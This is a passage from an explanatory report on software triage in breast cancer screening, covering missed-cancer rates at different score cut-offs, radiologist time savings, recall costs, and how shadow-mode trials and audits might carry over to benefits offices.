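| Lowest-scored 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

If nobody had read the lowest-scored 70% of examinations, the programme would have missed 107 cancers that radiologists found, and its sensitivity would have fallen by about 1.4 percentage points from 76.7%. The 625 interval cancers would not have added to that loss, because radiologists had already given those women a clear result. But they do affect how often a "confidently normal" label is wrong. About one in 6,700 of these examinations belonged to a woman with cancer if only the cancers that radiologists found are counted, and about one in 970 if interval cancers are included. Some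 of the interval cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening.

The rate of missed cancers rises quickly as the cut-off moves up. In the lowest-scored half, the programme would miss one screen-detected cancer for every 24,200 examinations left unread. Between the 50th and 70th percentiles of score, it would miss one for every 2,400 additional unread examinations. The rate rises to one in 1,100 between the 70th and 80th percentiles, and one in 460 between the 80th and 90th. A programme should judge a proposed cut-off by the last group of examinations it adds, because the very safe examinations at the bottom lower the average miss rate.

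A few of the software's mistakes would have been obvious to people. Both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 cancers a score of 3 or more on a 1-to-5 scale of suspicion.

In Hovda and colleagues' study, the 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 147 interval cancers, 96 of which radiologists had not sent to a consensus conference. Sending all of the top 1% to a conference would have raised the share of examinations discussed from 8.8% to 9.2%. This safety net could in principle recover almost as many cancers as the programme would lose by leaving 70% of examinations unread. It would recover fewer in practice, because radiologists had already discussed the other 51 at a conference and had recalled 21 of those women for tests that found nothing.

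### How much time fewer readings save

In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated that replacing one of the two mammogram readers with software at all 16 Norwegian breast centres would save 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. They allowed one minute per reading, more than the measured average of 41 seconds. At that rate, reading took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of the radiologists' total work, and replacing one reader would halve the number of readings.

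An increase in recalls could easily cancel the time saved. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind allowed an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, so one extra recall takes as long as 60 readings. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recall work would grow by 4.6 person-years, from 6.2 to 10.8, while the software would save about 3.3. On the same assumptions, the extra recall work would equal the saving at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

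MASAI stayed well within that limit. Its recall rates were 2.2% with the software and 2.0% without it, according to Eisemann and colleagues. At the Norwegian times, the extra recalls would take two hours per 1,000 women, while having fewer readings would save nearly 15 hours. This comparison leaves out consensus conferences and the work of installing and monitoring the software. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind conclude that the main benefit of such software may be better detection, since the time saved is modest.

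Using the same one-minute figure, double reading took about 800 hours for each cancer it found in the lowest-scored half of the Norwegian examinations, and about 15 hours between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A programme could set its cut-off by deciding how many hours of a radiologist's time it would spend to find one more cancer, given what else she could do with those hours.

### What carries over to other fields

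MASAI saved work by reducing two readers to one. The same rule would add work in a benefits office where one caseworker decides each application, because having a second caseworker review the riskiest 10% would mean 10% more decisions. Going from one reader to none is a bigger step, and neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested it. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed studies in which software cleared women without any reader, but all of those studies simulated this on past data.

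Screening evidence is also more informative about automatic "no" answers than automatic "yes" answers. The software in PRAIM and MASAI didn't diagnose anyone with cancer. A high score led to another look, and a recalled woman had further tests before anyone treated her. A benefits office that pays or refuses people automatically has no intermediate step, so a wrong answer takes effect at once. The mix of cases also differs. More than 99% of screened women don't have cancer, which gives the software a large group of similar, healthy cases to clear. An office where a third of applicants are ineligible may have no comparable group.

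In PRAIM, the software tagged every examination while radiologists continued to read them all, so Eisemann and colleagues could count the cancers among the "normal" ones before any programme relied on the tag. This sequence is the most useful part of the study for other organisations to copy. For a few months, a benefits office could have caseworkers decide every application while the system recorded what it would have decided, without showing them.

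Such a trial would find applications that the caseworker got right and the machine got wrong, provided that somebody established the correct answer when they disagreed, but it would miss applications that both got wrong. In Norway, radiologists found 107 cancers in the 70% of screenings that the machine scored lowest and missed 625. Researchers know about the 625 only because the women later became ill and a cancer registry recorded it. Someone who receives a benefit by mistake has no symptoms that would later reveal the error. To find these shared errors, the office's random audits would have to include applications on which the caseworker and the machine agreed. In content moderation, even a thorough audit may not settle whether a post breaks a rule.
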